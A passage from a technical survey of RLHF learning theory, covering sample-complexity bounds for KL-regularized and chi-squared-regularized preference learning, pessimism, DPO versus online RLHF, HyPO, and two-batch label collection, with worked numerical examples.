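The upper bound contains $D^{*2}$ and the lower bound contains $C^*$, and the two bounds are far apart in the tabular case. With $S$ prompts and $A$ responses, $D^{*2}$ can be as large as order $SAC^*$ and $\log N$ is roughly $SA$, so the upper bound can be of order $\eta S^2A^2C^*/\varepsilon$. The lower bound comes from a problem with two responses, where $\log N$ is proportional to $S$, so it is of order $\eta SC^*/\varepsilon$.

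Ji and colleagues settled the question in May 2026. Up to logarithmic factors, the best achievable gap is

$$\frac{\eta\,SA\,C^*}{n}\;\;\text{when } n \text{ is above about } \eta^2SAC^*, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{SA\,C^*}{n}}\;\;\text{below that.}$$

The old upper bound was too high by a factor of $SA$, and the old lower bound was too low by a factor of $A$. KL-PCB with the count-based margin attains both rates without modification.

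Up to logarithms, the squared margin is $1/N(x,a)$. Since $N(x,a)$ is about $n\,d(x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|x)$, the squared margin is about $D^2(x,a)/n$. Averaging over $\pi^*$ and multiplying by $\eta$ gives the improved upper bound, $\eta D^{*2}/n$. In the tabular case, $D^{*2}$ is the sum of the ratios $\pi^*(a|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|x)$ over all pairs $(x,a)$, which is at most $SAC^*$.

The factor $\log N$ disappears because each pair's margin depends only on its own labels, not on the size of the class. Ji and colleagues get the slow rate by applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the older bound $\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}|\Delta|$. Neither bound depends on how unevenly the prompts are distributed.

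As an illustration, take $S = 1000$ prompts, $A = 10$ responses, $C^* = 60$, $\eta = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the fast formula gives

$$n \approx \frac{\eta\,SA\,C^*}{\varepsilon} = \frac{5\times1000\times10\times60}{0.01} = 3\times10^8 .$$

The bound switches from the slow rate to the fast rate at $\eta^2SAC^* = 1.5\times10^7$ labels, so the fast formula applies here. The slow formula would give $6\times10^9$ labels. At the switch, the bound is $1/\eta = 0.2$. The untrained reference policy in the worked example is already within 0.17 of the optimum, so if every prompt looks like that example, the slow-rate bound never guarantees anything better than the reference policy.

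The guarantee is that $3\times10^8$ labels are enough for even the worst problem with these parameters, and many problems are easier. Suppose each prompt has one right answer with reference probability 0.01 and nine wrong ones that share the rest. The right answer has a ratio of 60, and each wrong one has a ratio of 0.4. The ratios at each prompt sum to about 64, compared with $A\,C^*=600$, so the count drops to about $3\times10^7$. That is 32,000 labels per prompt, of which 320 fall on the right answer.

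Nor has anybody proved that $3\times10^8$ labels are necessary. The fast-rate lower bound of Ji and colleagues applies only for $C^*$ up to $e^{\eta/4}$, which is 3.5 here, and at that value the formula gives about $1.7\times10^7$. (Their slow-rate bound extends to $e^{\eta/2}\approx 12$, which is still below 60.)

The proof of the fast rate includes a factor of $128\log^2(2SA/\delta)$, about 21,000 in this example, so the guarantee, taken literally, requires more than $6\times10^{12}$ labels. The constant in the matching lower bound, for problems with at least 65 responses, is below $10^{-6}$. The two proofs therefore establish how the number of labels scales with $\eta$, $S$, $A$, $C^*$ and $\varepsilon$, but their constants differ by more than ten orders of magnitude, so a developer could not use them to set a labelling budget.

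The gap is still open for rewards with shared structure. If the reward is linear in $k$ features, then $D^{*2}\le kC^*$ and $\log N$ is roughly $k$, so the general KL-PCB bound is of order $\eta k^2C^*/\varepsilon$. The tabular case is $k = SA$, where one of the two factors of $k$ turned out to be unnecessary. That factor is probably unnecessary beyond tables too, but Ji and colleagues leave the linear case and general reward classes to future work.

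### Two ways to make the problem hard

Ji and colleagues needed a different hard problem for each rate.

The proof for the fast rate makes the learner estimate many rewards at once. At each prompt, $A$ responses each have reference probability $1/(AC)$, and one other response has the rest. Each of the $A$ responses has an average reward of $\frac12+c$ or $\frac12-c$, independently of the others. The other response has a lower reward, chosen so that $\pi^*$ gives it about half the time. Each of the $A$ responses receives about $n/(SAC)$ labels, so the learner cannot tell the two cases apart if $c$ is around $\sqrt{SAC/n}$.

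The learner will get a constant fraction of the $A$ responses wrong, and each mistake increases the learner's suboptimality by about $\eta c^2/A$. Under a strong penalty, these increases add up to a total of order $\eta c^2$, or $\eta SAC/n$.

This construction stops working under a weak penalty, because finding one of the best responses is then enough. The textbook alternative has a single best response hidden among $A$ equally likely ones. Its gap is $\sqrt{A/n}$, but $C^*$ is close to $A$ in that problem, so the gap in terms of coverage is $\sqrt{C^*/n}$, and the number of responses adds no difficulty beyond what $C^*$ measures.

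Ji and colleagues avoid this by letting many responses tie for best. They first work out how hard it is to find a good response without the penalty when the reference policy is uniform over $A$ responses, $K$ of which are suboptimal. The best achievable gap is of order $K/\sqrt{An}$, up to logarithms, and choosing the response with the highest average label attains it. With 100 responses, the worst-case gap is about ten times smaller when 10 are suboptimal than when 99 are.

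More bad responses make the search harder, but they also raise $C^*$, which is close to $A/(A-K)$ when the penalty is weak. If about two thirds of the responses are bad, the search is nearly as hard as with a single best response, yet $C^*$ is only 3. This gives the factor of $A$ that the single-best construction could not produce. The other two factors come from giving the whole group a reference probability of $1/C$ and repeating the problem over $S$ prompts.

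The proof that such a problem is hard compares two versions of it that differ only in responses $i$ and $j$. In the first version, $i$ is one of the best responses and $j$ is slightly worse. In the second, they swap places. The data look almost the same in both versions, so a learner who often chooses $i$ when it is best will also choose it fairly often when it is not. Pairing up all the versions in this way shows that, in at least one of them, the learner puts a fixed share of its probability on suboptimal responses, at least $e^{-9}$, or about one part in 8,000.

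These results cover nearly every sample size when $\eta$ is large enough. Ji and colleagues show that with fewer than about $SAC^*$ labels, the worst-case gap shrinks by at most a logarithmic factor, so an algorithm that ignores the data does almost as well in the worst case as any other.

### What the learner pays without pessimism

Computing a margin of error for every possible response is often impractical with a neural network. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* therefore studies a learner that uses the fitted reward without subtracting this margin. This is called greedy sampling, although the resulting policy is still random.

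Its guarantee comes from the cap of $e^\eta$ on probability ratios, which also holds for the intermediate policy $\pi_s$ if the estimated rewards stay in $[0,1]$. The quadratic bound then implies that order $\eta\,e^\eta\log N/\varepsilon$ rating labels are enough, with no coverage coefficient. The paper uses preference labels, and its factor is larger. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the count is $6\eta\,e^{2\eta+1}\log(N/\delta)/\varepsilon$ times a coefficient that equals 1 when the data come from the reference policy.

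The paper correctly describes this as requiring only single-policy coverage, but the policy that must be covered is the reference policy, not $\pi^*$. An exponential factor takes the place of coverage of $\pi^*$, and its effect depends almost entirely on $\eta$. At $\eta = 5$, $e^\eta$ is 148, and for a table of rewards the rating-label bound is only about 2.5 times the pessimistic one with $C^* = 60$. The rating-label bound is also lower than the general KL-PCB bound, which uses $D^{*2}\log N$ and counts the entries of the table twice. At $\eta = 10$, the worked example has $C^*\approx 100$ and $e^\eta\approx 22{,}000$. At the $\eta$ of about 33 that Ziegler and colleagues used, the bound is too large to be useful.

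A version of the lucky-label example suggests that the exponential is not just an artefact of a crude proof. Suppose a prompt has two answers, each with average reward 0.5, so that the reference policy is optimal and $C^* = 1$, and the rare answer has reference probability $e^{-\eta/2}$. The learner collects $e^{\eta/2}$ labels, each 0 or 1. With probability of about 18%, the rare answer appears exactly once and its label is 1. A greedy learner with a table of rewards then gives that answer half the time. At $\eta = 20$, this loses about 0.22 after 22,000 labels. At $\eta = 33$, the same failure can happen after 15 million labels.

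So no greedy learner of this kind is guaranteed a small loss with 95% probability until it has more than about $e^{\eta/2}$ labels, however good the coverage of $\pi^*$. This threshold is a milder requirement than a factor of $e^\eta$ on every label count. It is unclear whether the true effect of skipping pessimism is closer to the threshold or to the factor.

The same paper covers preferences that are not based on a reward, where raters may prefer the first answer to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. It proves the first $1/\varepsilon$ offline guarantee for that setting, but with a factor of $e^{8\eta}$, which is about $2\times10^{17}$ at $\eta = 5$. Its experiments are all online and use $\eta = 1$, where $e^\eta$ is 2.7, so they give no evidence about greedy learning from a fixed dataset under a weak penalty.

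### Simulations

Zhao, Ji and colleagues tested their $1/n$ rate on three kinds of problem. The simplest was the two-response problem from their lower bound, which they ran with different reference policies. They averaged 100 independent runs at each sample size and fitted a line to the logarithm of the suboptimality against the logarithm of $n$. They report slopes consistent with $-1$, as expected if suboptimality is proportional to $1/n$. Suboptimality was also larger when the reference policy covered $\pi^*$ less well, but they did not fit how it grows with $C^*$, so the experiment supports the rate in $n$ more firmly than the proportionality to coverage.

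In the linear simulation described earlier, the uniform reference policy gave the best response a probability of 0.01, and the two policies that favoured bad responses gave it 0.001 and 0.0005. The losses under the three policies stayed a consistent distance apart on a logarithmic plot, as expected if coverage multiplies the loss by a constant.

The MNIST results fit the formula less well. If the loss were proportional to a coverage coefficient, the curves for the two reference policies would stay a fixed distance apart on logarithmic axes, but the gap faded as labels accumulated. This may be partly because the two policies were not very different. The uneven one gave every digit at least half its uniform probability, so it could at most double $D^2(x,a)$ for any image and digit.

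None of the three experiments compares KL-PCB with the same learner without the margin, so they do not measure how much pessimism helps. None uses a language model, and the largest has only 100 possible responses.

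## Coverage under other penalties

The need to cover $\pi^*$ comes partly from the reverse KL penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. A different penalty changes how much value the learner loses from a given reward error. It also changes the learner's target policy, so a bound may look better only because the target is easier.

### A family of penalties

Write $w = \pi(a|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|x)$ for the probability ratio at a response. An f-divergence is the reference policy's average of some convex function $f$ of this ratio, with $f(1)=0$:

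$$D_f(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a|x)\,f(w).$$

The learner still subtracts $\frac1\eta D_f$ from the reward. The chi-squared divergence is the average of $\frac12(w-1)^2$, and forward KL is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$.

| Penalty | $f(w)$ | Curvature $f''(w)$ | Weight on the squared reward error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | $(w-1)^2/2$ | $1$ | $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ |
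| Reverse KL | $w\log w$ | $1/w$ | $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,w = \pi$ |
| Forward KL | $-\log w$ | $1/w^2$ | $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,w^2$ |

The last column explains most of the differences between the penalties.

### Why chi-squared needs no coverage term

Zhao, Ji and colleagues derive these weights from $V(R)$, the best achievable penalized value at a prompt as a function of the rewards of all responses. If the reward of one response rises slightly, $V$ rises by that amount times the probability that the best policy gives that response. The best policy also shifts, but this has no first-order effect on $V$ because the policy is already optimal. The gradient of $V$ at $R$ is therefore the best policy for $R$.

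The learned policy $\hat\pi$ is the best policy for the estimate $\hat R$, so it is the slope of $V$ at $\hat R$, and

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi) \;=\; V(R)-V(\hat R)-\sum_a\hat\pi(a|x)\big(R(x,a)-\hat R(x,a)\big).$$

The right-hand side is the gap between $V$ and its tangent line at $\hat R$. This gap has no first-order term, so it is half the curvature of $V$ times the squared error. The curvature of $V$ is at most the inverse of the penalty's curvature. For response $a$, the penalty's curvature is $f''(w)/(\eta\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so its inverse is $\eta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}/f''(w)$.

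If $f''$ is at least $\alpha$ everywhere (mathematicians call such an $f$ $\alpha$-strongly convex), then

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{\eta}{2\alpha}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d,\,a\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(\hat R-R)^2\big].$$

The paper leaves out the factor of $\frac12$. The average on the right is over the distribution that produced the labels, so no change of distribution is needed and the average is of order $\log N/n$. Order $\eta\log N/(\alpha\varepsilon)$ labels are enough, with no coverage coefficient. For chi-squared, $\alpha = 1$. The algorithm, f-CB, fits the reward by least squares and outputs the best policy for the fitted reward, without pessimism. Zhao, Ji and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this in the worst case by more than constant and logarithmic factors, and they extend both results to preference labels.

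Under reverse KL, the curvature $1/w$ shrinks as the ratio $w$ grows, so moving more probability onto a response that the policy already favours becomes easier. Coverage enters the bound because an error on such a response then moves a lot of probability.

Zhao, Ji and colleagues found results consistent with this in simulations with a chi-squared penalty, using the same kinds of problem as for KL-PCB. In the two-response problem, suboptimality again fell like $1/n$ but no longer depended on the reference policy's coverage. In the linear problem with 100 responses, the curves for the three reference policies nearly coincided once the sample was large enough, whereas under KL they had stayed apart. On MNIST, the gap between the two reference policies closed quickly.

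However, each curve measures the distance to the optimum for its own reference policy, so two reference policies can have identical curves and still lead to policies of very different quality.

### The running example under each penalty

Both alternatives have a solution in nearly closed form. With $\lambda$ chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1, they are

$$\pi^*_{\chi^2} = \pi_{\text{ref}}\,\max\{0,\;\eta\,(R-\lambda)\}, \qquad \pi^*_{\text{forward}} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\eta\,(\lambda-R)} .$$

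The table applies them and reverse KL to the worked example at $\eta = 5$. Its last column gives the loss when the dataset contains no right answer, so the learner estimates 0 for everything and stays at the reference policy.

| Penalty | Probability of the right answer under $\pi^*$ | $C^*$ | The same probability if the reference gives it once in a million | Loss from missing the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
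| Chi-squared | 0.06 | 6 | 0.000006 | 0.025 |
| Reverse KL | 0.60 | 60 | 0.00015 | 0.17 |
| Forward KL | 0.80 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.48 |

The average squared error on the data is 0.01 in all three cases, so the chi-squared bound is $\frac52\times0.01 = 0.025$, which equals the loss. The loss is small because the target, the chi-squared optimum, is itself wrong 94% of the time, and the reference policy was already nearly as good by that measure. Zhao, Ji and colleagues give the same intuition for their result, that the penalty is strong enough to keep both $\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi$ close to the reference.

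Getting the right answer more often requires a larger $\eta$. Reverse KL gives the right answer 60% of the time at $\eta = 5$, but the chi-squared optimum does so only at $\eta \approx 60$, where the bound requires twelve times as many labels. The chi-squared optimum is always right once $\eta$ reaches 100, which is one over the reference probability of the right answer.

This holds generally. Suppose $m(x)$, the reference policy's mass on the best responses, has the same value $m$ at every prompt. A policy that samples from the reference but keeps only those responses has a chi-squared divergence of $\frac12(\frac1m-1)$, so the reward of $\pi^*$ is within $\frac{1}{2\eta}(\frac1m-1)$ of the best possible. To bring this below $\varepsilon$, the learner needs $\eta$ of order $1/(m\varepsilon)$ in the worst case. Putting that into $\eta\log N/\varepsilon$ gives

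$$\frac{\log N}{m\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

The coverage cost $1/m$ is back, along with the slow rate. The chi-squared penalty had moved it out of the coefficient and into $\eta$.

### Forward KL

Forward KL, in the last row of the table, behaves in the opposite way because it barely penalizes adding a new response. As the right answer gets rarer, its probability under $\pi^*$ approaches $1-1/\eta$ instead of zero, so the general cap $C^*\le e^\eta$ fails. If the reference gives the right answer once in a million, $C^*$ is 800,000 at $\eta = 5$, compared with 148 under reverse KL.

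If the reference policy never gives the right answer, the forward penalty is still finite. For $\eta>1$, the best policy gives the right answer with probability $1-1/\eta$, even though that answer cannot appear in the data. Zhao, Ji and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that every response has positive probability under the reference policy.

Developers may be using the forward KL penalty without intending to. Zhao, Ji and colleagues cite two 2025 analyses, by Tang and Munos and by Shah and colleagues, which found that when software automatically differentiates certain estimates of the reverse KL penalty, the result is, on average, the gradient of the forward penalty.

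Until 2026, the only guarantee for offline learning with forward KL came from *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*. It required on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples, and the data had to cover every policy near the reference. The chi-squared argument does not improve on this guarantee, because the curvature $1/w^2$ has no positive lower limit. A cruder measure of curvature has a positive lower limit, but that limit is proportional to the smallest reference probability of any response, and a bound based on it would grow with $C_{\text{all}}$. The argument behind KL-PCB also fails, because it relies on the squared error shrinking along the path from $\pi^*$ to $\hat\pi$, and under forward KL the corresponding quantity may grow or shrink.

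In May 2026, Zhao, Ji and colleagues found a route that avoids the path altogether. Suppose the estimate is pessimistic, so that $g = R-\hat R$ is never negative, and let $y = 1-\hat\pi/\pi^*$ at each response. They combine two facts about the suboptimality, which we can call $L$:

$$L = \frac1\eta\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\big[-y-\log(1-y)\big], \qquad L \le \sum_a \pi^*\,g\,y .$$

The first is exact. The second holds because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy for $\hat R$. A standard inequality for convex functions splits $2\pi^*g\,y$ into the term in the first formula plus a remainder that does not involve $\hat\pi$. This gives $2L\le L + \text{remainder}$, so $L$ is at most the remainder. Pessimism keeps the remainder quadratic in $g$, and the result is

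$$L\;\le\;2\eta\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}\Big(\frac{\pi^*}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big)^2 (R-\hat R)^2 .$$

This is the weight $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,w^2$ from the first table, evaluated at $\pi^*$. Their algorithm, FKL-PCB, subtracts the same kind of margin as KL-PCB and keeps its estimates at or above 0. It needs on the order of $\eta\,C^*D^{*2}\log N/\varepsilon$ labels in general, and $\eta\,(C^*)^2SA/\varepsilon$ when the reward function is tabular.

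The smallest reference probability no longer appears separately in the bound, so a terrible answer that the reference policy almost never gives does not increase it. A good answer that the reference policy rarely gives can still make the bound very large. In the example with $C^*=800{,}000$, the bound contains that number squared. Nobody knows whether the square is necessary. The matching lower bound, of order $\eta SA/\varepsilon$, uses a uniform reference policy, so it doesn't show how the number of samples grows with coverage. As with reverse KL, the fast rate slows to $1/\varepsilon^2$ when the penalty is weak.

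### Over-optimizing a learned reward

A model trained against a learned reward can keep scoring higher under that reward while its true quality falls. Researchers call this over-optimization, and the KL penalty is the usual defence against it. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that KL alone is too weak to prevent it, and they measure success by raw reward.

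The example has four answers to one prompt and $n$ labelled comparisons. Answer A has reference probability $\frac12$ and reward $\frac12$. Answers B and C each have reference probability $\frac{1}{2n}$. The learner knows that one of them has reward 1 and the other 0, but not which. The fourth answer has the remaining probability and reward 0. About 14% of the time neither B nor C appears in the data, and the learner has to guess. No method can correct a wrong guess about B and C, but a sensible learner would still do about as well as one that always gives A.

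When $n = 10{,}000$ and the guess is wrong, the KL-penalized policy at $\eta = 100$ gives the worthless answer almost every time and loses 0.5 compared with A. With a chi-squared penalty at the same $\eta$, the policy gives that answer 0.3% of the time and loses about 0.001. Huang and colleagues show that the KL-penalized policy's loss stays bounded away from zero whenever $\eta \ge 2\log n$ (18.4 here). In that range, the policy also gives every response in the dataset less probability than the reference policy did. Several groups have reported that training with KL-based methods lowers the probability of both preferred and rejected responses.

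A well-chosen KL penalty works in this example, with a loss of only about 0.01 at $\eta = \log n \approx 9.2$. Huang and colleagues need a more elaborate construction to show that every strength of KL penalty can fail. Their claim is also limited to KL *without pessimism*. With $n$ ratings and 95% confidence, KL-PCB's margin would be about 14 for both B and C and zero for A, so KL-PCB would choose A. But that margin is hard to compute for a neural network, whereas a chi-squared penalty needs only the probabilities that the two language models assign to a response.

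The chi-squared penalty works because it grows at least as fast as the damage it guards against. Write $\bar C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}]$ for a policy's average ratio, which is one plus twice its chi-squared divergence, and $s$ for the root-mean-square reward error on the data. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound given earlier for $\pi^*$ holds for any policy, so the reward error is at most $s\sqrt{\bar C(\pi)}$. The penalty subtracts $\bar C(\pi)/(2\eta)$, up to a constant. However far $\hat\pi$ drifts,

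$$s\sqrt{\bar C(\hat\pi)} - \frac{\bar C(\hat\pi)}{2\eta}\;\le\;\frac{\eta s^2}{2},$$

so the learned policy's own coverage drops out. For any other policy $\pi'$, the shortfall in raw reward is then at most

$$s\sqrt{\bar C(\pi')}+\frac{\bar C(\pi')}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta s^2}{2}.$$

The middle term is the loss from staying close to the reference, and the last is the loss from relying on the estimate. Choosing $\eta = \sqrt{\bar C(\pi')}/s$ balances them, for a total of $2s\sqrt{\bar C(\pi')}$. A KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of the ratio, so it cannot offset the first term in this way.

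Huang and colleagues turn this into a training method, $\chi$PO, by changing one line of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Under a KL penalty the reward equals $\frac1\eta\log w$ plus a constant for each prompt, so DPO puts $\frac1\eta\log w$ in place of the reward in the Bradley–Terry model. $\chi$PO uses $\frac1\eta(w+\log w)$ instead, where the extra $w$ comes from the chi-squared penalty. The logarithm is still needed because the optimum under the chi-squared penalty alone gives some responses probability zero, and then the reward can't be recovered from the policy. Any positive weight on the logarithm gives the same guarantee.

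With a suitable $\eta$, $\chi$PO needs order $\bar C(\pi')\log N/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons to come within $\varepsilon$ of $\pi'$, where $N$ is now the number of candidate policies. The Bradley–Terry model adds a factor exponential in the reward range. Apart from that factor, the count agrees with the one derived above from f-CB's bound, because $\bar C = 1/m$ for the reference policy restricted to the best responses. The coverage-free bound and this one apply to nearly the same penalty. They differ because the coverage-free bound measures loss in penalized value and this one measures loss in reward. The number of comparisons in Huang and colleagues' guarantee grows faster as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, but the guarantee compares the learned policy with any policy the data cover, rather than with the optimum of the penalized objective.

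The right $\eta$ depends on $\bar C(\pi')$, which the learner does not know. A fixed $\eta$ chosen without it works for all $\pi'$ at once, but $\bar C(\pi')$ in the sample count becomes $\bar C(\pi')^2$. The chi-squared penalty is also very conservative for long text. At $\eta = 100$, with rewards in $[0,1]$, it limits each response to 101 times its probability under the reference. For a 200-token response, this allows an average increase of about 2% in each token's probability, compared with 65% under reverse KL at the same $\eta$.

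## What new samples and new labels change

A partly trained model can generate responses that are not in the original dataset. Researchers call two different ways of using these responses "online". In one, a reward model trained earlier scores them. In the other, the developer pays raters to label them, and only these new labels add information about the true reward.

### New responses, old reward model

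Song and colleagues compared two ways of training on the same fixed set of human comparisons. The method they call online RLHF fits a reward model to the comparisons, then trains the policy on its own samples, which are scored by the reward model and also used to measure the KL penalty. DPO skips the reward model and never samples from the policy. Both methods aim at the same optimum, and earlier work had treated them as equivalent.

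A DPO policy $\pi$ implies a reward, $\frac1\eta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant for each prompt. Song and colleagues assume that this reward and the reward model both have an average squared error of at most some small $\varepsilon_R$ on the reference policy's responses. With rewards in $[0,1]$, the suboptimality of online RLHF is at most of order $C_\kappa\sqrt{\varepsilon_R}$, where $C_\kappa$ is the local ratio for a KL budget of $\kappa = 2\eta$. DPO's bound has the all-policy ratio $C_{\text{all}}$ instead, and they prove that DPO can fail completely when $C_{\text{all}}$ is infinite.

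Their counterexample has three responses, and the reference policy gives nonzero probability to only the first two. Suppose DPO's implied reward is too low by $\sqrt{\varepsilon_R}$ on both. Their probabilities then shrink by a factor of $e^{-\eta\sqrt{\varepsilon_R}}$, and the missing probability goes to the third response. With $\eta = 5$ and $\sqrt{\varepsilon_R} = 0.01$, the third response gets 4.9%. The KL divergence from the reference policy is then infinite, so the penalized value is $-\infty$. This cannot happen in online RLHF, because a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\eta\hat R}$ gives the third response probability zero as long as $\hat R$ is bounded.

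DPO's actual training loss restricts the policy even less. Comparisons between the first two responses constrain only the ratio of their probabilities, so the policy could halve both without changing the loss. DPO still fails even when Song and colleagues rule out this freedom by assumption.

A real language model gives every response some probability, so the loss would be finite. If the third response had reference probability $10^{-200}$, a policy that gave it 4.9% of the time would lower the penalized value by about 4.5, with rewards between 0 and 1. But the theorem shows only that some policy with a small error on the data is this bad, not that training would find it. Song and colleagues conjecture that other offline methods of this type have the same weakness. The $\chi$PO method from the previous section is of this type, and its guarantee needs coverage only of the policy it is compared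 with, but that guarantee is for raw reward, not penalized value.

The bound for online RLHF is also looser than necessary. $C_\kappa$ can be extremely large, but a policy trained with a reward model with values in $[0,1]$ has a ratio to the reference policy of at most $e^\eta$, and the same proof works with $e^\eta$ in place of $C_\kappa$.

Sampling from the policy makes the KL penalty apply to the responses the policy actually gives, but it does not improve the reward estimate. If the optimization is exact, online RLHF reaches the same policy as a learner that uses a fixed dataset and allows no margin of error, so the lower bounds for fixed datasets apply to it too. Song and colleagues conjectured that this policy has no useful guarantee when the data cover only $\pi^*$, because a KL penalty is too weak to act as pessimism. Explicit pessimism was known to work, but they considered it impractical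 for language models.

*Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) has since found a one-step problem in which the learner without pessimism fails in this way. Its labels are ratings, but the conjecture concerned comparisons, so the original question is not quite settled. The same paper notes a 2021 result by Xiao and colleagues that, without a KL penalty, a greedy learner matches a pessimistic one in the worst case over all bandit problems. Pessimism does better on problems where the data cover the optimal policy well.

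### Improving on responses nobody labelled

A reward model can still be right about a response that never appeared in the data. Song and colleagues give an example with three responses, where the features of the second are the average of the features of the other two. The dataset contains only the first and second responses. If rewards are linear in the features, learning that the second response is better than the first by 0.5 implies that the third is better than the first by 1.

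If the reference policy is uniform and $\eta = 1$, the optimal policy gives the three responses 19%, 31% and 51% of the time. Both labelled responses become less likely, including the one that raters preferred. Researchers had seen this drop in real DPO training, and in this example it is what should happen. The improvement depends on the linear features. Song and colleagues note that without such structure, DPO can just as easily raise the probability of a bad response.

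### HyPO

Song and colleagues used their analysis to design hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which needs no reward model. At each training step, the developer computes the DPO loss on a batch of human comparisons. The developer then samples responses from the current policy and uses them, without labels or scores, to estimate and penalize the KL divergence.

The HyPO experiments used two small models, with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, to summarize Reddit posts, with three random seeds each. GPT-4 judged the summaries.

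| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The lower divergence is expected, since the method adds a penalty on it. The win rates are better evidence, though standard deviations of about two points make the result for the smaller model less certain. Song and colleagues acknowledge that full online RLHF still had a higher win rate.

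They also fine-tuned the last four layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, the original model scored 8.10, the DPO model 7.75 and the HyPO model 8.09. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares models' answers to the same instructions, the win rates after correcting for length were 26.0% for the original model, 28.4% for DPO and 30.7% for HyPO. The three models' averages over five standard knowledge and reasoning tests differed by less than half a point.

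These experiments support penalizing KL on fresh samples. They don't test the coverage theorem directly, since nobody varied the coverage of the reference policy.

### Buying labels in two batches

New labels are more valuable because the developer can collect them for responses that the reference policy rarely gives. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) analyse a simple way to do this.

1. Label $m$ responses from the reference policy and fit a first estimate $\hat R_0$ by least squares.
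2. Form the intermediate policy $\hat\pi_0$, proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\eta\hat R_0}$.
3. Draw new prompts from $d$ and label $n$ responses from $\hat\pi_0$.
4. Fit a final estimate $\hat R$ to all $m+n$ labels and output the policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\eta\hat R}$.

Up to constant factors, $m = \eta^2D^2\log N$ and $n = \eta\log N/\varepsilon$ are enough for suboptimality $\varepsilon$, where $D^2$ is the reward-error coefficient.

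The first batch is just large enough to make the reward estimate accurate to within $1/\eta$ at every response. The final estimate meets the same bound because the fit includes the first batch.

This accuracy bounds the policy ratio. By the quadratic bound, the suboptimality of the final policy is at most $\eta$ times its average squared reward error under an intermediate policy $\pi_s$, which corresponds to some reward function $f$ between $R$ and $\hat R$. Both $f$ and $\hat R_0$ are within $1/\eta$ of the true reward, so they differ by at most $2/\eta$. Therefore

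$$\frac{\pi_s(a|x)}{\hat\pi_0(a|x)} = e^{\eta\,(f(x,a)-\hat R_0(x,a))}\;\cdot\;\frac{Z_{\hat R_0}(x)}{Z_f(x)} \;\le\; e^2\cdot e^2 = e^4 \approx 55 .$$

Here $Z_f$ and $Z_{\hat R_0}$ are the normalizing constants for the two reward functions, and they differ by at most a factor of $e^2$ for the same reason as the numerators. The second batch of labels comes from $\hat\pi_0$, so the error under $\pi_s$ is at most 55 times the error on that batch. This factor does not depend on how well the reference policy covers $\pi^*$.

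With $\eta = 5$, $D^2 = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and with constants and $\log N$ left out, the first batch is $25\times100 = 2{,}500$ labels and the second is $5/0.01 = 500$, for a total of 3,000. If all the labels are on the reference policy's responses, coverage multiplies the whole count, which becomes $5\times100/0.01 = 50{,}000$. The gap widens as the target gets stricter, and at $\varepsilon = 0.001$ the counts are 7,500 and 500,000.

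Including the factor $e^4$ raises the second batch from 500 to about 27,000, which makes the comparison less dramatic. A larger first batch helps. If its accuracy is $0.6/\eta$ instead of $1/\eta$, the ratio bound drops to $e^{2.4}\approx 11$, and the two batches come to about 6,900 and 5,500. The total is roughly 12,500, a quarter of 50,000.

The two-batch method also avoids the lower bound for fixed datasets. That bound comes from a problem where the reference policy produces an informative response only once in $C$ samples, while $\pi^*$ produces one about half the time. After the first batch, the intermediate policy produces one at least 12% of the time, however large $C$ is. For small $\varepsilon$, no method can succeed with far fewer samples than the second batch uses, because the lower bound of order $\eta\log N/\varepsilon$ also applies to learners that choose their own responses.

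The weak point is the first batch, which has to estimate the reward of every response, including terrible ones. In the earlier example of two good answers and a terrible one that the reference policy gives once in a million, $D^2$ is a million, so the first batch takes 25 million labels at $\eta = 5$. KL-PCB, which uses a fixed dataset and pessimism, needs only about 1,000 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$, because $D^{*2}$ is about 2. It would make more sense to stop refining the terrible answer's reward estimate once the answer is clearly bad, but the guarantee doesn't allow for that. Zhao, Ye and colleagues also give a version with the local ratio $C_\kappa$ instead of $D^2$. In that version coverage multiplies the whole label count, and they leave open whether it could be an additive term instead.

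Two batches are much easier for a developer to organize than having raters label each new version of the model. Zhao, Ye and colleagues contrast their method with hybrid methods, which start from a fixed dataset and then need about as many rounds of new data as there are possible actions.

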